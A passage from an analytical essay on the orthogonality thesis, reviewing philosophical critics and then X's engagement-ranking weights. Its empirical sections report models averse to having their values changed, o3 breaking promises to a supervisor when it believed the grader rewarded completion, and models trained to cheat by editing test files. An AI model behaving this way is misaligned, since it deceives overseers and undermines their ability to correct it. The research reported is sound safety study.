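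Parfit's man is therefore a poor example of a brilliant planner. His preferences conflict over time, but strange goals don't have to. Street also describes someone who feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it, and this person can plan for Tuesdays without conflict. A paperclip maximiser wants the same thing every day, so its preferences don't conflict over time either.

Bostrom's distinction answers the moral objection that a rational being would never make paperclips at the cost of human lives. What a planner can do to the world depends on its skill, even if we call its failure to choose better ends irrational. A burglar, for example, can be irrational to want a worthless stamp collection and still be very good at picking the lock.

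But a definition cannot show that this skill can keep growing without any moral understanding. Bostrom says that the thesis "could still be true" if a mind can have the skill without the understanding, but whether it can depends on how minds work. For example, a machine that deals with people has to predict that they will resent a broken promise. It might learn this without caring about promises itself, or learning to predict people well might also shape what it wants.

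### One kind of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use a similar distinction against the argument that AI could destroy humanity. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is orthogonality, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens human existence. They accept both premises, but only because they think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

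Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An ordinary chess program is like the soldier because it considers only the board. To threaten humanity, it would have to step back and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to step back this far should also be able to ask whether winning is worthwhile.

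Müller and Cannon illustrate this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, much stronger version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. They do not seem to expect it to think that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the machine could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

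Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim doesn't mean being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether promises matter, because people can. But intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström then argues that, to a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. In that sense, the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, everything else being equal, would be false.

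This part of the reply changes the subject. Müller and Cannon mean something moral by those words, and the machine could understand them in the same way. Häggström has a better answer: give the claim a fixed meaning. Suppose it means that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine can agree and still carry on, since it isn't trying to avoid either of these.

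Häggström also denies that reflection would normally change a final goal, since the agent would judge any new goal by its present one. There are exceptions, as when a stronger AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses, and promises to maintain 10^17 paperclips in a heap the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, if it agrees. The maximiser gives up its old goal because, judged by that goal, the outcome with more paperclips is better.

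The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the maximiser could not see that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips. Häggström answered that an agent that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, since it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which may be false if all three premises of the moral objection are true. Häggström is sceptical of the premises but recommends giving them some probability, which lowers the estimated risk from AI without reducing it to zero.

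Häggström has the stronger argument on the main point. The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary depends on whether something affects how many games the machine wins. Being switched off does, while the dishonour of a bribe does not, unless other people react to it. Considering the world beyond the board gives the machine more facts to use but does not change its goal of winning. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post that is otherwise critical of the thesis, likewise allows that moral reasoning could emerge in choosing the steps towards a final goal while the goal remains fixed.

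Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that an agent could have moral insight without moral motivation. They object that this needs a defence and would make orthogonality unnecessary. They are right that it needs a defence, but their second objection seems mistaken, because the orthogonality thesis allows for an agent that sees what is right and doesn't care. They are also right that we can learn little from the fixed goals of game-playing programs about systems broad enough to escape human control. Häggström's examples can't provide the missing evidence, because he stipulates that the machine has a fixed goal.

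Their criticism applies only to the argument about superintelligence. They grant that highly capable instrumental AI could cause "significant damage" if people design or use it badly, and that this might even be catastrophic. A system does not need to understand the wider world to be dangerous in this way, so the concession can apply even to a program that only ranks a feed.

### Coherence as a route to ethics

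Petersen offers a different argument from intelligence to ethics, which begins with the vagueness of goals. Nobody can program a machine simply to "maximise paperclips", because that leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. There are too many such questions to answer in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.

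Learning requires a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and whatever standard the machine used to correct its goal seems to be its real goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma and returns to it in *Machines learning values* (2020) as one of three philosophical problems for teaching values to machines. In the earlier paper, he answers that the standard can be coherence. The machine tries to make all its goals and beliefs fit together, without treating any as beyond revision. If it finds that its goal both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, it has to revise a goal or belief.

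Coherence alone is not enough to produce ethics. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who pointed out that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. Petersen therefore adds an argument about identity. Software can copy and split itself, so there may be no fact about whether the machine that finishes a plan is the one that started it. A shared goal, which Bostrom calls a "teleological thread", connects the two.

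A machine in such a thread wants its successors to pursue its goals. Petersen argues that it should also see itself as the successor of its designers, who wanted paperclips that people could use. The designers' goals are connected with other people's, without sharp boundaries between them. The machine ends up looking for a coherent way to combine everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this may be all that ethical reasoning is.

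The weakest step is the one from wanting successors to share one's goal to adopting the goal of one's designers. A paperclip maximiser wants its successors to share its goal because that will lead to more paperclips. Adopting its designers' wishes doesn't serve its goal in this way, so it has no reason to do so unless it already cares what they wanted. Similarly, a plumber may hope that her children will take over her business without concluding that she should have become a baker like her parents.

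Petersen presents the argument as devil's advocacy and gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He could still find every step plausible, since six independent steps that are each 82% likely have only about a 30% chance of all being true. He also exempts goals so simple that a machine has nothing to learn, such as producing objects of an exact alloy, shape and size. Many recommender objectives seem to fit this exception. Total watch time, for example, is a sum of logged numbers, and a program can calculate it without any information about why anyone wanted people to watch.

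### Agents that revise their goals

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that even goals that look simple depend on theories about the world, so an agent's understanding of its goal is likely to change as it learns, even if the words stay the same. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second, whose definitions depend on physical theories that might turn out to be wrong. If someone in the eighteenth century had built a machine to collect phlogiston, the substance then thought to escape from burning objects, the machine would have had to give up or work out what its makers would have wanted instead once it learned that phlogiston doesn't exist.

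This makes it harder to predict what a learning agent will do with an instruction. It gives no reason to expect the new interpretation to be kinder than the old one, and Totschnig does not claim otherwise.

The second argument, which Totschnig considers incontrovertible, concerns whether the agent would accept its goal. An agent with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value, so it would adopt only goals that its values supported. Those values might come from objective facts, reason, the agent's evolution or its own will, and Totschnig expects the agent to change its original goal in all four cases.

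But a machine could understand everything philosophers have written about justifying goals without that knowledge affecting its choices. A Go program with this knowledge would still choose the move most likely to win, unless its design allowed the knowledge to change its goal. Totschnig's argument requires that a machine stop pursuing a goal once it judges that the goal lacks support, which is close to the third premise of the moral objection. People often do this, and future machines might too. That possibility is enough for Totschnig's more modest claim that fully autonomous AI cannot be excluded, but not for his claim that we can "be sure" a general AI would refuse to pursue just any goal we gave it.

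Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of controlling a superhuman AI are both unfounded. But an AI that gave up paperclips for a goal nobody could predict might be just as dangerous.

Some newer critics also dispute that goals are stable. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, concedes that very strange minds are possible but rejects the assumption that a "dumb target" would survive open-ended reflection. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who predicts a real paperclip maximiser, since showing that such a mind is possible does not establish what reflection would do to the systems people build.

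Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that means-ends reasoning does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument also weakens the replies by Häggström and Dung, which both rely on an agent's reasons to keep its current goal. But an agent with no compelling reason to keep its goal may have no reason to adopt a better one either. In discussion of the paper, Southan says that it does not assume moral realism, and agrees that even if realism is true, a pure egoist might want to stay one.

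## Objections from how minds are formed

Bostrom's graph puts intelligence and goals on separate axes, but evolution and machine training shape skills and goals together. The two might therefore be linked in practice even if they are separable in principle. This objection challenges the no-correlation claim and, to some extent, the buildability claim, but it mostly doesn't affect the possibility claim.

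### The cost of a replaceable goal

The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning engineers can build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning a finished system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. The essay's argument is about orthogonality at runtime.

The route planner has full runtime orthogonality because its score is separate from its world model and its search. A model-free policy, by contrast, is a learned rule that picks an action directly from the situation, without predicting the consequences. Training adjusts the rule by trial and error until its actions earn a lot of reward, and the trained system doesn't store the goal separately.

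A model-free version of the route planner might store one arrow for each junction, pointing to the exit that has led to the quickest trips to the station. Following an arrow takes a single lookup. A planner that compared every route ten junctions ahead, with three exits at each, would have to score 59,049 routes (3^10) before the first turn. But the planner adapts more easily if a driver asks for a route past billboards instead, because it needs only a new score, while the arrows still point to the fast road. The model-free version may also have no record of where the billboards are, because they did not affect the reward during training.

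Engineers often accept this loss of flexibility to save computation. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods with a world model perform impressively across many benchmarks but are more complex and slow to run. *Orthogonality is expensive* concludes that a fully replaceable goal is one end of a trade-off and that we shouldn't expect it by default.

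Learning without a fixed goal may be less of a disadvantage than the essay suggests. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) describes an agent that learns about an environment without any reward and receives its goal afterwards. On the locomotion tasks in D4RL, a standard benchmark, it matched ordinary agents that had trained on a single task with full access to the rewards. This doesn't show that the flexible agent took as few resources to train.

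Even if a goal is hard to replace after training, that difficulty gives no advantage to humane goals, because the goal is easy to replace beforehand. A developer who wants billboards can run the same trial-and-error training with a billboard reward and get arrows that are just as good for that purpose. Readers of the essay made a similar point, replying that the orthogonality thesis concerns which systems are possible, so design is what matters.

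Another reader suggested that large models trained on human data have a more limited kind of orthogonality, because they are good at pursuing any goal a person might plausibly have. Paperclip maximising would then be an unlikely goal for such a model, but fraud, which is a very common human goal, would still be possible.

### Between independence and convergence

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without giving every agent the same ones, and that minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed. Taylor rejects the strong form of orthogonality that Yudkowsky describes, in which combining a goal with high intelligence adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Taylor also rejects the opposite extreme, the "Diagonality Thesis", which holds that final goals converge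 to a single point as intelligence increases.

Taylor argues, among other things, that very intelligent agents are likely to lose inconsistent preferences, while weak agents lack the computing power to be fully consistent. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay $1 for each swap it prefers. A trader can lead it from juice to coffee, then to tea, then back to juice, leaving it with the same drink and $3 less. If very intelligent agents do lose such preferences, intelligence affects the form that values take, which counts against the strong form of the thesis. But the paperclip maximiser's preferences are already consistent, so we learn little from this about whether an intelligent agent's values will be kind.

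Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. In the earlier example, the north road took 20 minutes normally and 40 in a jam, which happened on one day in five, and the south road always took 35. An observer who saw only the planner's choices could describe it in two ways:

- It gives a jam a probability of 1/5 and counts every minute equally. The average costs are 24 for the north road and 35 for the south.
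- It gives a jam a probability of 1/3 and counts minutes on jam days at half weight. The average costs are 20 and about 29.2.

The second pair of costs is the first multiplied by 5/6. The cost of any other road would scale the same way, so the two descriptions always predict the same choice. Taylor reasons that values probably change with intelligence because beliefs do, but considers this weaker than the argument from consistency. It does seem weak. The example shows that choices alone don't reveal what an agent values, but a programmer who wrote the score to measure minutes knows which description is right. More traffic data would improve the planner's estimate of how often jams occur without changing the score.

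Taylor models a reasoner with limited computing power using logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among programs. Some of these statements cannot be proved or disproved, and the algorithm may end up giving them any probability, but it keeps revising those probabilities to fit its other beliefs. Taylor thinks values may be similar, partly arbitrary but subject to revision on reflection. For example, people who have thought more about decision theory may be more willing to accept that most people are too cautious when they bet. This makes the oblique view plausible for people and for machines that work out their values by reasoning. The view is less persuasive for a program with a fixed formula for its score, since better reasoning about the world need not change the formula.

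Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, but admits it is unclear what question this is an answer to. The AI theorist Wei Dai replied that alignment seems as important as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values match ours, or what ours should be. Taylor agrees that obliqueness does not imply that superintelligences will be morally good.

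### Values in evolved and designed minds

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues for a closer connection between intelligence and goals. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poison that might have killed it, so its sense of taste does in advance what natural selection would have done later. Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" and includes pain, fear, learned associations and social norms among them. They do not add up to a single score, and they also direct attention, since animals mostly notice what matters to their survival.

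Heylighen thinks any real intelligence needs values to direct its attention in this way. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences (30^60), more than there are particles in the universe. The real world offers far more options than a chessboard. An agent that built a neutral picture of everything before consulting its goal would never finish, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem. Heylighen concludes that the possibilities would overwhelm a machine that judged every step only by its effect on paperclips.

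The argument applies only partly to designed systems. A capable machine needs some way to ignore most possibilities, and what it ignores will depend on its goal. But chess programs select promising moves by estimating who is winning, and they beat the best human players without any concern for people. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to track the price of steel and ignore sunsets. Its plans would only need to be good enough to defeat its competitors, who also have to ignore most possibilities.

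Evolution also doesn't reliably produce humane values. Heylighen says that natural selection promotes selfishness at the most basic level, and warns that AI agents able to copy themselves might evolve to compete with people for electricity. He considers today's AI safer because companies and users select it for usefulness. In each case the values depend on what selection favours, which is a reason to doubt that they come from intelligence itself.

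Heylighen's argument about language models is based on the text they learn from. A model that predicts human writing will probably complete "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation, because that is what people usually write. Heylighen also says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest human flesh as a raw material. Training on human text is a good reason to expect decent answers by default. But people also write crime novels and instructions for fraud, and a good predictor must be able to continue those too.

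Predicting text is also only part of how current models learn. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually automated, scores the results. Lambert (2026) reports in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that, overall, RL now uses more computing than the initial training on text. Values learned from human writing may survive RL, but the grader can reward different ones.

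### What language models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have anything like a consistent set of values. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer, and swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured whichever came first.

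They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the average utility of *x* is 1 point higher and both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If a model's answers contradict one another too often, no set of utilities will fit them well.

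The fit improved as models got larger. Circular preferences, like those in the tea, coffee and juice example, fell below 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These results support Taylor's prediction that more intelligent agents have more consistent preferences. But the results come from choices between sentences and may not predict how a model would act.

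Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also tended to have more similar values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models had learned from overlapping collections of text. A better learner may pick up more of the attitudes in that text. Researchers could separate this explanation from the possibility that intelligence itself leads to the same values by comparing equally capable models that had learned from very different writing.

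The shared values were only partly humane. Larger models tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion, but also to having their values changed in future. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Presumably no developer had chosen these preferences.

Although the models' values were similar, developers can change such values after the initial training. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizen assembly, using profiles based on US census data, and retrained a model to match the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations not covered in the retraining.

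### What reinforcement learning adds

A system can also learn a goal that its trainers never intended. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. The two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the coin is at the right-hand end of the level.

Language models might similarly learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards, which is hard to detect while the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They generated documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while its leadership demands honesty. A second set swapped what the grader rewards with what the leadership demands. They trained one copy of a model on each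 set and compared the copies' behaviour.

In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete a coding task only by using it. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a capabilities-focused RL run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

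| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Both late copies came from the same version of o3, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain the gap. Anyone who saw only the copy that broke 9% of its promises might have concluded that it valued honesty. The other copy's behaviour suggests that this honesty depended largely on what the model thought the grader wanted.

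The late version might just have been better at absorbing the documents. Højmark and colleagues tested this with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where preferences attributed to the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law conflicted. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preferences more often on average, while results changed less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. Better absorption is therefore a less likely explanation. However, the study covers only one training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and the added documents could have changed the models in other ways.

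Training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour can have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding problems in a way that led them to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. Højmark and colleagues gave the original and cheating versions documents about which style of Python code the grader preferred. The original version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. The shifts were smaller for Kimi K2.5, at 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models seem to have learned to please graders in general as well as to edit test files.

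Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one possible pressure and proposes that more varied training makes a model more likely to start seeking reward.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model guesses what the grader wants in 1% of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 50% of the rest. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by its success rate, the odds of guessing what the grader wants grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. After 26 rounds, the model does this in more than half of its attempts. Guessing what the grader wants might help with every task, whereas a trick that works on only one task in 100 gets this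 boost only on that task.

The starting point matters too. If the model began by guessing what the grader wanted in 10% of its attempts, it would be doing so in more than half of them after 13 rounds. The research group Geodesic studies this "rich-get-richer" effect in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. The same effect could help humane values, since a habit of honesty learned from human writing would start with an advantage over rarer habits. But that advantage is not enough if the grader consistently gives higher scores to dishonest answers.

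### Where a correlation would come from

These experiments give little support to the idea that trained models' goals vary freely. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values clustered more tightly as the models became more capable, and Højmark and colleagues found that models' behaviour increasingly followed what the models believed the grader rewarded. The no-correlation claim is therefore probably false for some groups of language models, because a model's capability helps predict what it will prefer or do.

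But greater capability did not consistently come with more humane goals. In *Utility Engineering*, more capable models tended to be more averse to coercive power. During the o3 run, training for capability made the model's honesty depend more on what it expected the grader to reward. This second result would be surprising if intelligence itself produced humane goals, but is easier to explain if goals depend on the text a model learns from, the behaviour its grader rewards and whether its developers include safety training.

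As with the route planners, competence and humane goals could still be correlated because of people's choices. If the companies with the most capable models also did the most careful safety training, high capability would be a sign of better goals, but only as long as those companies kept doing it.

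## How a recommender keeps its goal apart from its predictions

In many recommenders, one component predicts how a user will react to each post, and a separate formula sets how much each reaction counts. Programmers can change that formula without changing the predictor, just as they can change how a route planner scores routes without changing its map. Nobody wrote a language model's preferences down as a formula, so researchers have to infer them from its answers.

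### What happens when someone opens a feed

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, first published parts of its ranking code in 2023. The documentation that X (2026) released in May describes roughly these steps for its main feed, called For You:

1. The system fetches the user's recent likes, replies and other reactions, along with the list of accounts the user follows.
2. It gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts. To find others, one network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers match the user's best.
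3. It looks up details such as each post's author, then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.
4. A model predicts the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying, lingering on it or blocking its author.
5. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
6. It adjusts some scores, selects the highest and removes any posts that break its rules on spam or violence.
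7. The user's reactions join the history that the system fetches next time, and engineers can use them to retrain the model.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code X released in August 2026, describes a system that starts with a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35, leaving 15 spare in case the final checks remove some. By that release, the model was making about 60 predictions for each post, including how many seconds the user would spend looking at it.

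The weighted score in step 5 is

Score = Σ *w*ᵢ × *P*(action *i*)

where *P*(action *i*) is the predicted probability that this user will take action *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight X gives to that action. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) describe the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as a judgement by the platform. If the model gives posts a 10% chance of a reply and only 2% of viewers reply, engineers know from the data that the model needs correcting. But data about replies cannot show, by itself, that a reply should count ten times as much as a like.

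This design was already in use by 2023. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The published weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* endorses the high weight on negative feedback, such as marking a tweet "not interested", because it let users teach the system what they didn't want. According to a 2021 press report that Milli and colleagues cite, TikTok's system predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

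JOPR explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people have already done. In the August 2026 code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report has a weight of −234, which led people to claim wrongly that one report cancels 468 likes. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.0234, so they nearly cancel. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect, so a weight partly reflects how often people do something and not just how much X cares about it.

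### The same predictions in a different order

An invented example shows how much can depend on the weights. Post A is an insulting remark about the user's football club, and post B explains how to fix a bicycle brake. The system predicts whether the user will reply to each post, whether they will like it, and whether they would call it "worth my time" in a survey.

| | Reply | Like | "Worth my time" | Score with weights 10, 1 and 0 | Score with weights 0, 0 and 1 |
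|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05 = 1.05 and B scores 10 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.40, so the insult comes first. With the second set and the same predictions, the brake guide comes first.

A company could also compromise by keeping the weights of 10 for replies and 1 for likes while raising the weight on "worth my time". The two posts tie when that weight reaches 1.625, where each scores 1.375. Above that, the brake guide ranks higher.

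Better predictions do not move the system from one objective to the other. Suppose an improved model finds that the user's chance of replying to A is 0.15. Under the first weights, A's score rises to 1.55 and its lead grows. If the model also finds that the user has only a 1% chance of calling A worth their time, A's score stays the same, because the first weights multiply that probability by zero. A ranker could therefore put a post at the top even when it is almost certain that the user will regret reading it.

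### Weights in practice

For some time, X published its recommender's code without the real weights, so outsiders could see which reactions it predicted but not which ones raised a post's ranking. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the version released in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines, working backwards from the finished feed to find where each number came from. The default model predicted 15 kinds of engagement, and the code listed 30 ranking weights. Every weight was set to 0.0, which would make the weighted sum for every post zero, and the real values were supplied from outside the code.

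X's August 2026 release included the parameters for weighting different signals, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot. These weights have kept changing, and Mick records in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December.

X's response to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction, shows what this separation allows. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, says the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait. The predictor was presumably accurate, since angry posts do get replies. X responded by boosting predicted replies to friends' posts. Bier calls this a 15-fold boost, but in the code that JOPR describes, the weight rises from 5 to 20, or fourfold, for original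 posts by people who follow each other. Bier says the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This is an executive's account of the company's own product, not a published experiment, but a new weight could plausibly have a large effect even if the predictions did not improve.

Other changes to the weights barely affect the ranking. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking system and ran it on tweets about the 2024 US election. They then tried the weights X published in August 2026, which cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 and also give quote posts a weight of 5. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.995, where 1 means identical. One likely reason is that posts with a high chance of a like often have a high chance of a reply too. Changing the weights matters most when the predictions would put the posts in different orders, as they do for the insult and the brake guide.

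Some feeds let users make these choices themselves. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed on the social network Bluesky that lets people inspect the ranking and change it.

### Goals outside the weights

Part of the objective is in the rules that run after the weighted predictions are summed, so replacing every weight would not replace all of it. For example, JOPR reports that a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, which favours variety regardless of how the user is predicted to react.

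Rules can also serve the company. Bekavac and Mayer found that in the 2023 releases, X multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run in the 2025 version, but the checkmark is still an input to the model that predicts engagement. The code alone doesn't show whether the checkmark only helps the model predict accurately or also preserves some of the old advantage, which could happen if paying authors built up larger audiences while X was boosting them.

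The way the system combines predictions also affects which posts it promotes. In a weighted sum, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao tested a rule that keeps the weights but shrinks the score of any post with few predicted replies and quote posts. In their simulation, this reduced the share of exposure going to tweets linking to low-credibility sources by up to about 8%. They also tried 2,083 sets of weights in the ordinary sum. None achieved even 80% of the new rule's reduction in the exposure gap between low- and high-credibility sources.

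However, the rule did not push down tweets whose claims a language model had rated as misleading. Li and Gao explain that predicted reactions carry little information about whether a claim is true. To rank posts by accuracy, a platform would therefore need a new kind of prediction, not just new weights on likes and replies. Similarly, the "worth my time" column in the invented example exists only if someone surveys users and trains a model on their answers. The model-free route planner had the same problem with billboards.

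Engagement also affects which posts reach the ranking stage. X says it has eliminated all hand-engineered features and that its model learns what is relevant to each person from their engagement history. If a similarity search trained this way never finds the brake guide, changing the ranking weights cannot move the guide to the top of the feed.

The logged data also reflect earlier objectives, because a ranker learns mainly from reactions to posts that previous versions showed. Suppose a feed uses weights of 10, 1 and 0 for a year and shows people mostly arguments. Its logs will contain millions of reactions to arguments and few to repair guides, and some people who dislike arguments will have left. If engineers then switch to weights of 0, 0 and 1, the model's predictions may be least reliable for the posts that the new objective favours.

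Some newer systems have no separate list of predicted actions to weight. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), from TikTok, describes a model that takes a user's history and generates a numerical description of the next item to look for. The system then finds real items close to this description. The model learns from records of what people interacted with, so engineers partly set its goal by choosing those records, as they would elsewhere by choosing weights. The model may also take an "expected target action" as an input, which can restore some of the separation between goal and prediction. Engineers could, for instance, ask for an item the user is likely to share instead of one the user is likely to watch.

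TikTok uses X-Rec to find candidates for one category of content, so a later stage ranks them. The report measures success in live tests by engagement, which rose about 4.1% in that category and 0.01% overall after two launches.

Bekavac and Mayer report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Merging large language models (LLMs) with a recommender could make its objective harder to locate, but could also make the objective easier to change if engineers or users can describe what they want in words. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* already doubts that publishing part of X's code brings much clarity, since the role of Grok, X's language model, in choosing posts is unclear.

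### Whether the thesis applies

There are several reasons to doubt that a ranker whose weights can be replaced is an example of the orthogonality thesis, even though it looks like one.

A recommender is a narrow system that can predict what millions of people will click without understanding why anything matters to them. Bostrom's wording still covers it, since "more or less any level of intelligence" includes modest levels. But opponents of the thesis can accept this example, because they expect moral insight to come from a broad understanding of the world, which a click predictor lacks. A narrow system can still be unsafe, as Müller and Cannon concede about instrumental AI, but a recommender's narrowness limits what we can infer from it about broader minds.

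X can switch on a feature in which Grok labels each post's political inclination and other qualities, such as whether it is spam. Bekavac and Mayer found that nothing in the released ranking code used the political label. The system could therefore hold information about a post without it affecting the post's position, until an engineer connected the two. This resembles the idea that an agent could know moral facts without being moved by them. The resemblance is limited because Grok only supplied labels and had no opportunity to change the objective.

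It is also unclear whether a ranker has a goal of its own. Training pushes the prediction model towards accurate forecasts, and the formula only adds up numbers. Neither has to search for ways to raise a user's total engagement over the coming months. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay by Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, argues that making recommenders serve users better should be a priority for people who want to do good. The question of whether recommenders pursue goals came up in the comments, where one of the two said that those trained with reinforcement learning could carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that most such systems seem to repeat what worked in the past.

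Shah's description fits a system that scores one batch of posts at a time. Such a system can still have a goal in Dung's thin sense, because the weighted score describes a reliable pattern in what it shows. Anyone who thinks goals require planning can treat the system as an analogy for the thesis instead of an example.

The company, not the recommender, chose the objective, which matters for deciding who is responsible. It also raises another doubt, because a harmful feed may reflect the company's priorities, or what it found easy to measure, rather than what clever systems come to want. The weighted score may not even be the company's final goal. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use A/B tests to find the ranking algorithms that bring users back, so the score is partly a means to that end. But the thesis is not about where goals come from, and a paperclip maximiser could also have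 got its goal from its designers.
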